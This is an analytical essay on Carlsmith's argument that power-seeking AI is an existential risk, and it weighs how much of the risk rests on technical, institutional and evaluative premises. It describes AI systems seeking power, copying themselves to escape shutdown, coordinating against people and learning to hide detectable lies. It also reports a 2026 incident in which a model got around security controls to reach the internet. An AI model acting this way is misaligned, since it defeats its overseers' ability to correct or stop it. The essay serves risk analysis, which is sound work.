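The alternative is that people notice the power-seeking and stop it, which he calls correction. Sometimes this would be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder to remove a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Success depends partly on what the AI can do, which is mostly a technical matter, and partly on how well people respond.

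### What the technology contributes

An AI system could outperform the best individual scientists and still lose to a large, well-equipped organisation, especially one with its own AI that worked as intended. The system would also need time and materials to gain strength, because better chips or new weapons require factories, laboratories and repeated experiments. Carlsmith points out that such activity is hard to hide. How far AI would have to surpass people to overcome these obstacles is a technical question.

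Public ownership of the computers would not change how well AI systems can work together. Human conspirators have to recruit each other, and any of them may reveal the plot. Copies of one AI system might share information and coordinate much better than a human group, and Carlsmith thinks even systems with different objectives might cooperate against people.

The speed of AI progress is harder to classify because it depends on both technical facts and people's choices. Carlsmith does not think the danger requires a sudden jump in ability, but faster progress gives people less time to learn from failures. AI systems that do AI research may keep speeding up progress or run into diminishing returns. People also choose whether to let these systems do that research without a pause, and anyone with a rival has a reason to allow it.

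The economic system also affects what a power-seeking AI could obtain. In a market economy, an AI with money could rent computers and hire people, some of whom would do illegal work. It might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want. Money buys less in a planned economy, so the AI would have to get resources through officials. But if it gained control of the planning office, it would control much of the economy at once. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the argument is a reason to doubt that central planning would make this part of the premise less likely.

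### Why warnings may not be enough

Carlsmith expects that a serious failure would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. A frightening enough failure might even bring worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. But he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots, the smaller failures he expects to come first.

One reason is technical. Developers can see a problem without being able to solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch.

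Another problem is institutional. Some developers will carry on after a warning because they think the risk is small, or because they will accept it for profit, power or an advantage over a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still unsolved. He thinks this is partly because so many countries and companies are involved and because others suffer most of the harm from their emissions. The planned economies of the twentieth century also burned a great deal of coal, so the problem is not unique to capitalism.

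Premise 5 is conditional on premises 3 and 4, so it applies only if earlier warnings have failed to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. In that case, the technical problem is probably harder, or institutions weaker, than expected. A good response to a small incident is therefore stronger evidence against premise 4 than against premise 5.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, the disadvantage of using a safer method, can build up over time. Suppose two developers start with equally good systems. The careless one improves its systems by 10% a month, and the cautious one, which uses some of its computing power for safety, improves them by 8%. After two years, the careless developer's systems will be about 55% better than the cautious developer's.

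These numbers are invented, but the example would work the same way for two companies, two armies or two public laboratories. The tax would also matter after a disaster, because people trying to stop a misaligned system would probably use AI of their own. Carlsmith notes that they would be at a disadvantage if the tax made their AI weaker.

Anthropic's latest delay gives a rough idea of the time lost. In November 2026, it postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six- to 12-month lead he estimates over Chinese models.

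A law that required every company to take the same alignment measures would remove the competitive disadvantage of taking them within one country, but rival states could remove it between themselves only by agreement.

### Three precedents for restraint

Carlsmith gives three examples of people limiting a technology more than its apparent benefits would have suggested. He presents them as his impressions of the history, and readers have to infer what part markets played.

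After several well-known accidents, countries such as the United States used much less nuclear power than they might have. Markets probably contributed, because electricity companies had to raise money for reactors from investors, who could fund coal or gas instead. France's state-owned electricity company kept building reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although France's lack of domestic fuel may also explain this. The case shows that societies can hold back from a technology, but not that they do so in the right cases, since Carlsmith thinks the cutbacks may have done more harm than good.

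Nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries by 2021 than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and nobody used them in war in that period. Markets had little to do with this, since governments build and buy the weapons. If anything, selling nuclear equipment abroad would have made restraint harder, which is one reason governments control such sales. The nuclear case is the most relevant precedent for how states act under rivalry pressure. States held back from something with obvious military value, although the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads.

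Carlsmith thinks the reasons for restraint on human cloning were mainly ethical. Markets may have pushed slightly the other way, because some people would presumably pay for a clone. But a country that bans cloning does not fall behind its neighbours, so there is almost no equivalent of the alignment tax. A country or company that holds back on advanced AI gives up far more, which makes cloning the least reassuring of the three.

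### The response to the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 gave people a chance to respond to warnings about AI itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In September, another of its models got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. The company responded quickly both times, but its first response did not prevent a second, similar failure.

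Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. At the same time, so many customers were using GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to a $200 plan. Slowing down would cost a company in that position a lot of revenue.

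Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, did not follow an incident at the company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if security was not good enough by January.

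Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve future models. For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The comparison is loose because the 14-day wait is an experiment, but it suggests that a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

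#### Whether markets help to correct the problem

Amodei believes markets can also spread good practice. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, competition for staff lowers the risk, and a planned economy would need another way to reward careful labs.

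But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the safety gains justify the race.

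Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that companies can correct themselves at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei had not delayed selling Anthropic's shares to the public despite his worries. The sale went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion. Karpf also argued that outside monitors have little effect unless a government can punish what they find, as it can with banks.

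The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, lacks such penalties. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei now thinks that only a law would make every company comply. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. One bill, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence.

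#### Agreements between rival states

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

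These steps could help with correction, because a country that hears about a failure early has more time to act, but they do not slow either country down. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments also still disagreed about American limits on chip exports. The state has a larger role in China's economy than in America's, but this has not ended the rivalry between the two countries.

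The companies responded within weeks, but by early December 2026 the binding part of the response had not arrived. The incidents also did far less damage than premise 5 assumes, and a trillion-dollar disaster would probably bring a much stronger reaction. But people may have less time to correct mistakes, since METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. There is no strong reason to raise or lower the 40%.

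### Whether losing control would be bad

Premise 6 is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. It is a value judgment, like the dam engineer's premise that the flood would be a disaster.

Carlsmith gave 95% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he thinks a future run by systems with objectives nobody intended would very probably be worth far less than the futures humanity could otherwise reach. He disagrees with people who expect any sufficiently intelligent system to discover the right values for itself, and gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not give it the goal of winning.

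He objects to humans losing power by accident, before they understand what they are giving up. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI forever. Some AI systems might deserve moral concern and even political rights, and sharing power with them might be the best choice.

The main reason for a lower figure is that the AI systems might create something valuable themselves. They might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or share some human values despite their flawed objectives. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that intelligent agents tend to learn to cooperate, though he thinks it unwise to depend on this when the agents are much more powerful than people. Superforecasters gave the premise 40%. Using that figure with Carlsmith's other five would lower his overall estimate from 5.1% to about 2.2%.

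A change of economic system would not justify a similar reduction. The definition of an existential catastrophe covers every future that people could realistically reach, including those in which they replace their economic system. Losing control to AI would close off those futures too, so the 95% should stay the same even if humanity would have a poor future under the economy that produced the AI, whether capitalist or centrally planned.

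## Measuring how much of the probability rests on each kind of premise

The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument requires all six premises to be true, so removing any one of them removes all of the risk. Removing premises one at a time therefore can't show how much of his 5% estimate rests on each kind. If nobody ever deployed a misaligned system, premise 4 would be false, and all of the risk would seem to depend on institutions. If APS systems turned out to be impossible, premise 1 would be false, and all of the risk would seem to depend on technology. The test attributes 100% of the risk to each premise, or 600% in total.

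The test fails because every step is necessary. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, calls this kind of argument conjunctive. The disaster happens only if every condition holds, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough.

Removing conditions is more informative in a disjunctive model. In the dam example, the 40% chance of an unrepaired leak came partly from inspectors missing it and partly from the owner delaying repairs. Perfect inspectors would lower the figure to 25%, and a prompt owner would lower it to 20%. Neither change removes all the risk, so comparing them gives some indication of how much each cause matters.

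A chain of necessary steps needs other measures. Three are useful, and each suits a different question.

### Share of the discount

If Carlsmith had been certain of all six premises, his estimate would have been 100%. His doubts reduced it to 5.1%. We can call this reduction the discount and calculate how much of it comes from each premise.

The number of percentage points a premise takes off the estimate depends on where it comes in the order, so it is not a good measure of how much the estimate rests on that premise. Carlsmith gave 65% to both premise 1 and premise 4. Premise 1 takes 35 points off the running total because it comes first, while premise 4 takes off only about seven, from 20.8% to 13.5%.

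Counting halvings avoids this problem. A premise with a probability of 50% halves the estimate once, and one with 25% halves it twice. By the same reckoning, a 40% premise counts as 1.32 halvings. Carlsmith's six premises together halve the estimate 4.28 times, so premise 3 supplies 1.32 of the 4.28, or about 31%. The general formula is

share of premise i = ln(p_i) / ln(P),

where p_i is the probability of the premise, P is the product of all the probabilities, and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is why the shares add up to 100% in any order.

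| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Halvings | Share of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 0.32 | 7.5% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| 4. Deployment and harm | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 1.7% |

These shares measure how much each premise lowers the estimate, not how much it contributes to the risk, so the 14.5% for premise 4 does not mean that deployment decisions are responsible for about a seventh of the danger. A critic of capitalism who thinks competition makes reckless deployment certain would give premise 4 a probability of 100%. Its share of her discount would then be zero, even though she blames deployment decisions more than Carlsmith does. Someone who trusted companies completely to avoid bad deployments would give premise 4 a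 tiny probability, and its share would be very large.

The shares are also unstable because the probabilities are. If Carlsmith had given premise 3 a probability of 20%, its share would have been 44%, and at 60% its share would have been 20%.

Under this formula, splitting a premise into steps doesn't change its total share, which helps when people disagree about how to divide an argument. If someone splits premise 3 into two steps whose probabilities multiply to 40%, the shares of the two steps add up to the same 30.9%. The number of steps may still influence the probabilities that people choose. One possible reason for the multiple stage fallacy, according to Carlsmith, is that forecasters may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.

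### Setting a group of premises to certainty

Another approach is to assume that every premise in a group is true and see how high the estimate rises. This amounts to dividing the total by the probabilities of the premises in the group. With premises 4 and 5 certain, Carlsmith's estimate becomes

5.1% / (0.65 × 0.40) ≈ 20%.

If those two premises represent how people handle dangerous AI, bad handling could raise the risk to at most 20% on Carlsmith's numbers. The other 80% is the chance that the technology, the incentives or the alignment problem does not turn out as the argument requires, plus a small chance that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe.

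If premises 1 to 3 were certain, Carlsmith's estimate would rise to about 25%, which still leaves about a 75% chance that people avoid disaster.

Assuming premises 4 and 5 are true raises the estimate by about 15 percentage points, and assuming premises 1 to 3 are true raises it by about 20. Assuming all five are true raises it by 90, because the estimate stays low as long as either group is in doubt.

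If premises 1 and 2 both rise to 90% in estimates made after 2021, as the evidence on capabilities and agents suggests, the total rises from 5.1% to 8.0%. The share of the discount that comes from premises 4 and 5 rises from 45% to 53%, although their probabilities stay the same. As the technology becomes more certain, any remaining optimism has to depend more on how people will deal with it.

### Proportional change

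For judging a possible change, the simplest measure is the ratio of the new estimate to the old one:

new P / old P = new p_i / old p_i.

Halving the probability of any premise therefore halves the total. In this sense all six premises matter equally, including the one about incentives, which lowers the total only a little. They differ in how easily a policy or an economic system could change them.

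A change of ten percentage points affects the total more when the premise has a lower probability. Lowering premise 5 from 40% to 30% cuts the total by a quarter, to 3.9%, while taking ten points off premise 6 cuts it by only about a tenth, to 4.6%. When several premises change, the ratios multiply, so lowering two premises by a fifth each leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original risk.

Because no probability can exceed 100%, raising the probability of premise 5 could multiply the total by at most 2.5, while lowering it could divide the total by any number. One very low answer can therefore outweigh several high ones.

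Proportional change is also the measure needed for recalculating the risk under another economic system, because it requires only the premises that would change.

### The superforecasters' figures

The superforecasters' combined answers from May 2023 show that people can arrive at a low number in different ways. The table compares these answers with Carlsmith's, using the running product at each step.

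| Premise | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' product so far | Share of the superforecasters' discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 80% | 3.6% |
| 2. Incentives | 52% | 90% | 72% | 1.7% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% | 8.8% |
| 4. Deployment and harm | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% | 48.5% |
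| 6. Catastrophe | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% | 14.8% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their lower total therefore comes entirely from premises 4 to 6. Combining their figures for the first three premises with Carlsmith's for the last three would give about 10%, twice his total.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave similar probabilities for a trillion-dollar disaster, 13.5% and about 10%. They disagreed much more about premise 5, that a disaster on that scale would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith put that probability at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

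If premises 4 and 5 were certain, the superforecasters' total would be 17% and Carlsmith's would be 20%. If premises 1 to 3 were certain instead, their total would be only 0.5% and his would be 25%. The superforecasters expected the dangerous technology to arrive and people to cope with it.

Part of the remaining gap concerns values. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on premise 6 because it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Without that premise, his estimate would be 5.4% and the superforecasters' would be 0.5%, still about a tenfold difference.

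#### Why the answers multiply to 0.2% and the stated total is 1%

The gap between the superforecasters' two totals could arise even if everyone multiplied correctly. Each published figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and a different person can supply the median for each question.

Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two steps.

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
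|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the median answers to the two steps gives 4%, but the median of the forecasters' totals is 18%. Two of the three forecasters think the outcome is fairly likely, but for opposite reasons, and taking the median of each step separately hides this.

Some forecasters may also have judged the total probability directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of the premises. Good Judgment asked them whether the two methods gave different answers, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. It is impossible to tell from the published medians alone which explanation matters more.

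For measuring shares, the product has to be used. With the stated 1% in the formula, the six shares add up to 134%.

Changing the question changed the estimate more than changing the method did. In the same project, the superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%. If AGI arrives by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Their answers to the six premises imply only about 0.3% by 2070 once APS systems are feasible. The later date and the broader description of the disaster probably explain some of the difference, but a twentyfold gap makes it hard to treat their 5% for disempowerment as precise.

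Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments had not changed his mind much and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### The reviewers' figures

Open Philanthropy also published reviews of Carlsmith's report by 12 people, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise. The totals below are the products of those probabilities.

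| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
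| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his premise probabilities, and he was one of the reviewers who worried that long chains of premises bias estimates downward. For the reviewers as a group, multiplying the medians errs in the opposite direction from the superforecasters' case. The medians for the six premises multiply to 9.6%, but the median of the nine totals is 3.5%, which is Tarsney's. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive model built on Carlsmith's argument that gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, which would mislead a reader who took it as the typical reviewer's view.

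The estimates of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not fit the table because he answered Carlsmith's three-premise version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77% in total. Feasibility accounts for 61% of his small discount under the discount formula. This agrees with his explanation that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

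#### Which premises divide the reviewers

The low estimates come from doubts about different premises. Aschenbrenner gave his lowest figure to disempowerment because he thought correction would be fairly easy with many competing actors, good cybersecurity and help from other AI systems. Garfinkel gave his to alignment because he found it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that do not seek power. The anonymous engineer, who expected warning shots to prevent the worst failures, gave the lowest figure to deployment. The philosopher David Wallace, who left premise 6 blank, gave feasibility only 10%.

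It is still possible to ask which premises explain most of the spread in the totals. For each premise, one can calculate how closely the logarithm of a reviewer's answer moves with the logarithm of that reviewer's total. Leaving out Thorstad, whose total is thousands of times lower than anyone else's, the spread among the other eight divides as follows:

- alignment difficulty and disempowerment: about a quarter each
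- feasibility: a fifth
- deployment and harm: a sixth
- catastrophe: a tenth
- incentives: almost nothing

The reviewers therefore disagree most about the two mixed premises, which account for more than four fifths of the spread when Thorstad is included. Eight people are too few for the exact fractions to mean much, and much of the spread on deployment comes from the anonymous engineer's 10%. The reviewers wrote before AI agents were in wide use, so the disagreement about feasibility has probably shrunk since then.

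Judging by their explanations, several of the least worried reviewers relied on technical claims, while the most worried relied more on claims about institutions. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1% because he doubted that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and he still does. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument. Kokotajlo doubted that civilisation would respond adequately to warnings, and Soares expected so much incompetence that people could fail even if alignment were not very hard.

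These differences affect how much the economic system could matter. If Thorstad's 0.1% replaced Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, the total would be about 0.01%. Treating premises 4 and 5 as certain would raise it only to 0.05%, so no economy could make the risk large. For Kokotajlo, treating the same two premises as certain raises the total only from 44% to 51%, because he already expects people to handle the danger badly. Worse institutions would add little to his estimate, but much better ones could remove most of it.

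### Moving a mixed premise from one kind to another

The totals for each kind of premise depend heavily on how the mixed premises, 3 and 5, are classified. The table below counts premises 1 and 2 as technical, 4 as institutional and 6 as evaluative, and classifies 3 and 5 in three different ways. The columns give the institutional premises' share of the discount, and the total if all the institutional premises were certain.

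| Premises counted as institutional | Carlsmith: share | Carlsmith: total if certain | Superforecasters: share | Superforecasters: total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 15% | 8% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 4 and 5 | 45% | 20% | 71% | 17% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 76% | 49% | 80% | 29% |

The institutional share of Carlsmith's discount ranges from 15% to 76% depending on how the premises are classified, even though his probabilities stay the same. For the superforecasters, the classification of premise 5 (disempowerment) matters most, because nearly half of their discount falls there. Reclassifying premise 3 (alignment) changes their institutional share by only nine points. Whether "most of the caution in this estimate is about institutions" therefore depends on how we classify alignment and disempowerment.

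Splitting a mixed premise gives a fairer result than counting all of it as one kind. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports that workshop participants suggested dividing premise 3 into the likelihood that people build misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of creating aligned ones. They pointed out that safe and unsafe systems might exist side by side, with careful projects using the safe ones for defence.

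The discount formula still works when a premise is split into two parts that are both necessary. Suppose that premise 3 requires a hard technical problem, with a probability of 50%, and too little effort to solve it, with a probability of 80%, which multiply to 40%. The technical part then accounts for about 23% of Carlsmith's total discount and the institutional part for about 8%. Swapping the two probabilities would swap the shares. These figures are only illustrations, because Carlsmith did not divide the premise this way.

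Premise 5 is more like the leaking dam, because it could come true in either of two ways. The AI might be too capable for any response to stop, or people might fail to stop an AI they could have controlled. Suppose the first has a 20% chance, and people fail in a quarter of the remaining cases. The total chance is then 40%, the same as for the dam.

The discount formula cannot divide a sum, but we can still calculate the proportional change in the total. A perfect human response would lower premise 5 from 40% to 20%, halving Carlsmith's total to 2.6%. If someone kept the premise at 40% but put the unstoppable cases at 35%, the same response would lower the total only to 4.5%.

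## Recalculating the risk under a different economic system

In a 2024 cover story for Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, the journalist Garrison Lovely described a conflict between the trillion-dollar companies that want to make AI more powerful and profitable and the civil society groups that want it to reflect human values. He summarized it as "capitalism versus humanity". If he is right, several of Carlsmith's probabilities should be much lower in an economy without private owners, and multiplying all the probabilities again should give a much smaller total risk.

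### The dispute over Lovely's article

Several online commenters on the article disagreed with him. One accepted that competition between companies makes AI safety harder, but doubted that another system would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without private firms, and its accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl do not suggest that it took more care. By this reader's figures, it also spent a larger share of its national income on research in 1980 than the United States, Japan or Germany did. China's government promotes AI for security and national power, which have little to do with shareholders. Another reader thought that capitalism does speed up AI, because the owners of computing capital keep the income from it. Someone replied that this was probably true, but that the effect was too small to make the economic system a useful way of looking at extinction.

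Lovely had already heard a similar objection from the philosopher David Chalmers. In a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, he recalled Chalmers telling him that a socialist world would still have strong incentives to build AGI. Lovely allowed that this might be true, but he thought firms want AGI much more than governments do, because a government has to deal with the unemployment that would result when firms use AGI to save on wages.

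The strength of this motive mainly affects how soon APS systems arrive. His other answer to the critics, on premise 4, was that if extinction is an externality, firms will tend to pass the risk on to everyone else, and governments are more likely to pay to reduce it.

Lovely cited Google's response to ChatGPT as an example of firms making each other less careful. After OpenAI released the chatbot, Google declared a "code red", accepted more risk than before and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over objections from its staff. This pressure was specific to markets, and it changed Google's behaviour within months. But Lovely also gave Clearer Thinking reasons why caution might sometimes be more profitable. Capable models cost more to run, a chatbot with no safety features embarrasses the company that sells it, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the most profitable AI would not be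 fully independent.

Some people accept the risk for reasons other than money. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has said that AI could "displace us from existence" and that people "should not resist succession". A researcher could hold that view as easily in a government ministry as in a company.

### Does a growing economy produce dangerous AI?

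A broader argument against the present economy comes from post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of rising national income in wealthy countries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that advanced AI would be much more dangerous in an economy that aims for endless growth than in one that aims for "enough for all" within environmental limits. They do not estimate probabilities, but we can ask which of Carlsmith's premises each of their claims would change.

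| Claim or proposal | Premise it would change | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the energy and computing power that AI can use | 1, mainly its date | Whether rival countries accept the same limits |
| Prefer specialised tools to agents | 2 | Whether tools can do the same work, and who will pay extra for them |
| Stop training AI to pursue growth, and aim for "enough" | 3 | Mostly how training works |
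| Turn AI companies into non-profits or cooperatives | 4, and the effort put into 3 | How much of the pressure comes from markets |
| Develop AI in an international institution like CERN | 3, 4 and 5 | Whether rival states join |

O'Neill and colleagues' weakest claim is that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training it "to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Developers train models to predict text, please human raters and complete tasks, and none of these targets is national income. A company can want growth while its model learns a different goal, which is the problem Carlsmith worries about. The economic system does influence which proxies developers choose, as premise 3 already allows, but that effect is smaller.

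Their alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to the extreme. They contrast this with Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter, including people, into them. A satisficing system would have less use for unlimited power. It might still seek a good deal of power, because an AI charged with keeping eight billion people above a minimum standard could try to control anything that might push them below it. Developers would also have to get the system to adopt this objective, which is as hard as getting it to adopt any other. If a private company knew how to do that, it could already train satisficing systems under the current economic system.

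The claims about ownership are stronger, but they concern only the rivalry between companies. O'Neill and colleagues list a weaker arms race "between companies pursuing profit" among the benefits of a post-growth economy. A non-profit laboratory in a country with hostile neighbours would still have reason to hurry, and might feel further behind if its country had chosen slower growth. The international institution that O'Neill and colleagues propose would deal with this, but a group of capitalist countries could set one up too.

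They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, blaming the capitalist system for the mass unemployment and rising inequality he expects from AI. These may be good reasons to change the economy, but they are not steps in Carlsmith's argument.

### Who pays for the risk of extinction?

*Capitalism and the Very Long Term* (Venkatesh 2025) gives the most careful version of Lovely's point about externalities, in a philosophical argument about future generations. It treats capitalism as a matter of degree, so an economy can become less capitalist without abolishing markets.

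He imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology, perhaps a kind of AI, that is slightly useful but significantly raises the chance of human extinction. Alphabet's shareholders would consider the danger to themselves but not to billions of other people. Those people could in theory pay Alphabet not to deploy it, but each would be just as safe if someone else paid, so too few would pay. People not yet born cannot pay. Alphabet might therefore profit from deploying a technology that does far more harm than good.

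Venkatesh's other argument is that investors care too little about the future because they discount it. At a real interest rate of 1.7%, the long-run return on American government debt, an investor would choose $20 today over $100 in a century. Discounting matters less for AI, because the danger is closer. At 1.7%, a loss 20 years away counts about 71% as much as a loss today, compared with 98% at the 0.1% rate that the economist Nicholas Stern used for climate change. Managers are often more impatient than investors, though, and one who discounted at 10% would count the same loss only 15% as much.

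Both arguments are reasons to expect a public owner to be more careful under premise 4. But a government could also tax or regulate private companies until they behaved as if they bore the full cost. Venkatesh accepts this and suggests nationalising AI as another possibility. He doubts such policies would last while capitalism predominates, because wealthy owners can lobby, fund campaigns, influence the media and threaten to withdraw investment.

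The AI industry offers some evidence for each side. The accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 has no penalties, as Venkatesh would predict, but Amodei has asked for a binding law. *Ethics of the Far Future* rejects Venkatesh's conclusion, arguing that a commitment to future people does not require anyone to oppose capitalism.

When Venkatesh posted *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* on an online forum, one commenter objected that most economists already want to tax or regulate market failures, and that "well-regulated capitalism" would be a clearer name for his more modest proposal. Another wanted anticapitalists to explain why their past efforts had caused so much misery. A third answered that corruption and authoritarianism, two of the main reasons Marxist-Leninist states failed, can occur in any system. That affects how to interpret the historical record, because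 nearly all the evidence about planned economies comes from dictatorships.

### What state programmes did without markets

Biological weapons are a useful test because no company was competing to sell them to the public. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. So a planned economy did the more dangerous thing here, but mainly because of rivalry and secrecy.

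After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military cause until 1992. Soviet specialists found in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but the operators on duty during the 1986 disaster did not know this. In both cases the government could have borne the cost of the risk, as Lovely expects governments to do, but it hid the risk instead.

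The Soviet Union had no free press, independent courts or competitive elections, so dictatorship may have contributed more to these failures than planning did. France also put its reactors under state ownership and has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took place in a capitalist country with the profit motive largely removed. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project was still a race, because the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues carried on, since the war against Japan continued and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The project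 did take some precautions, such as calculating before the first test whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and its physicists went ahead only when they were satisfied that it could not.

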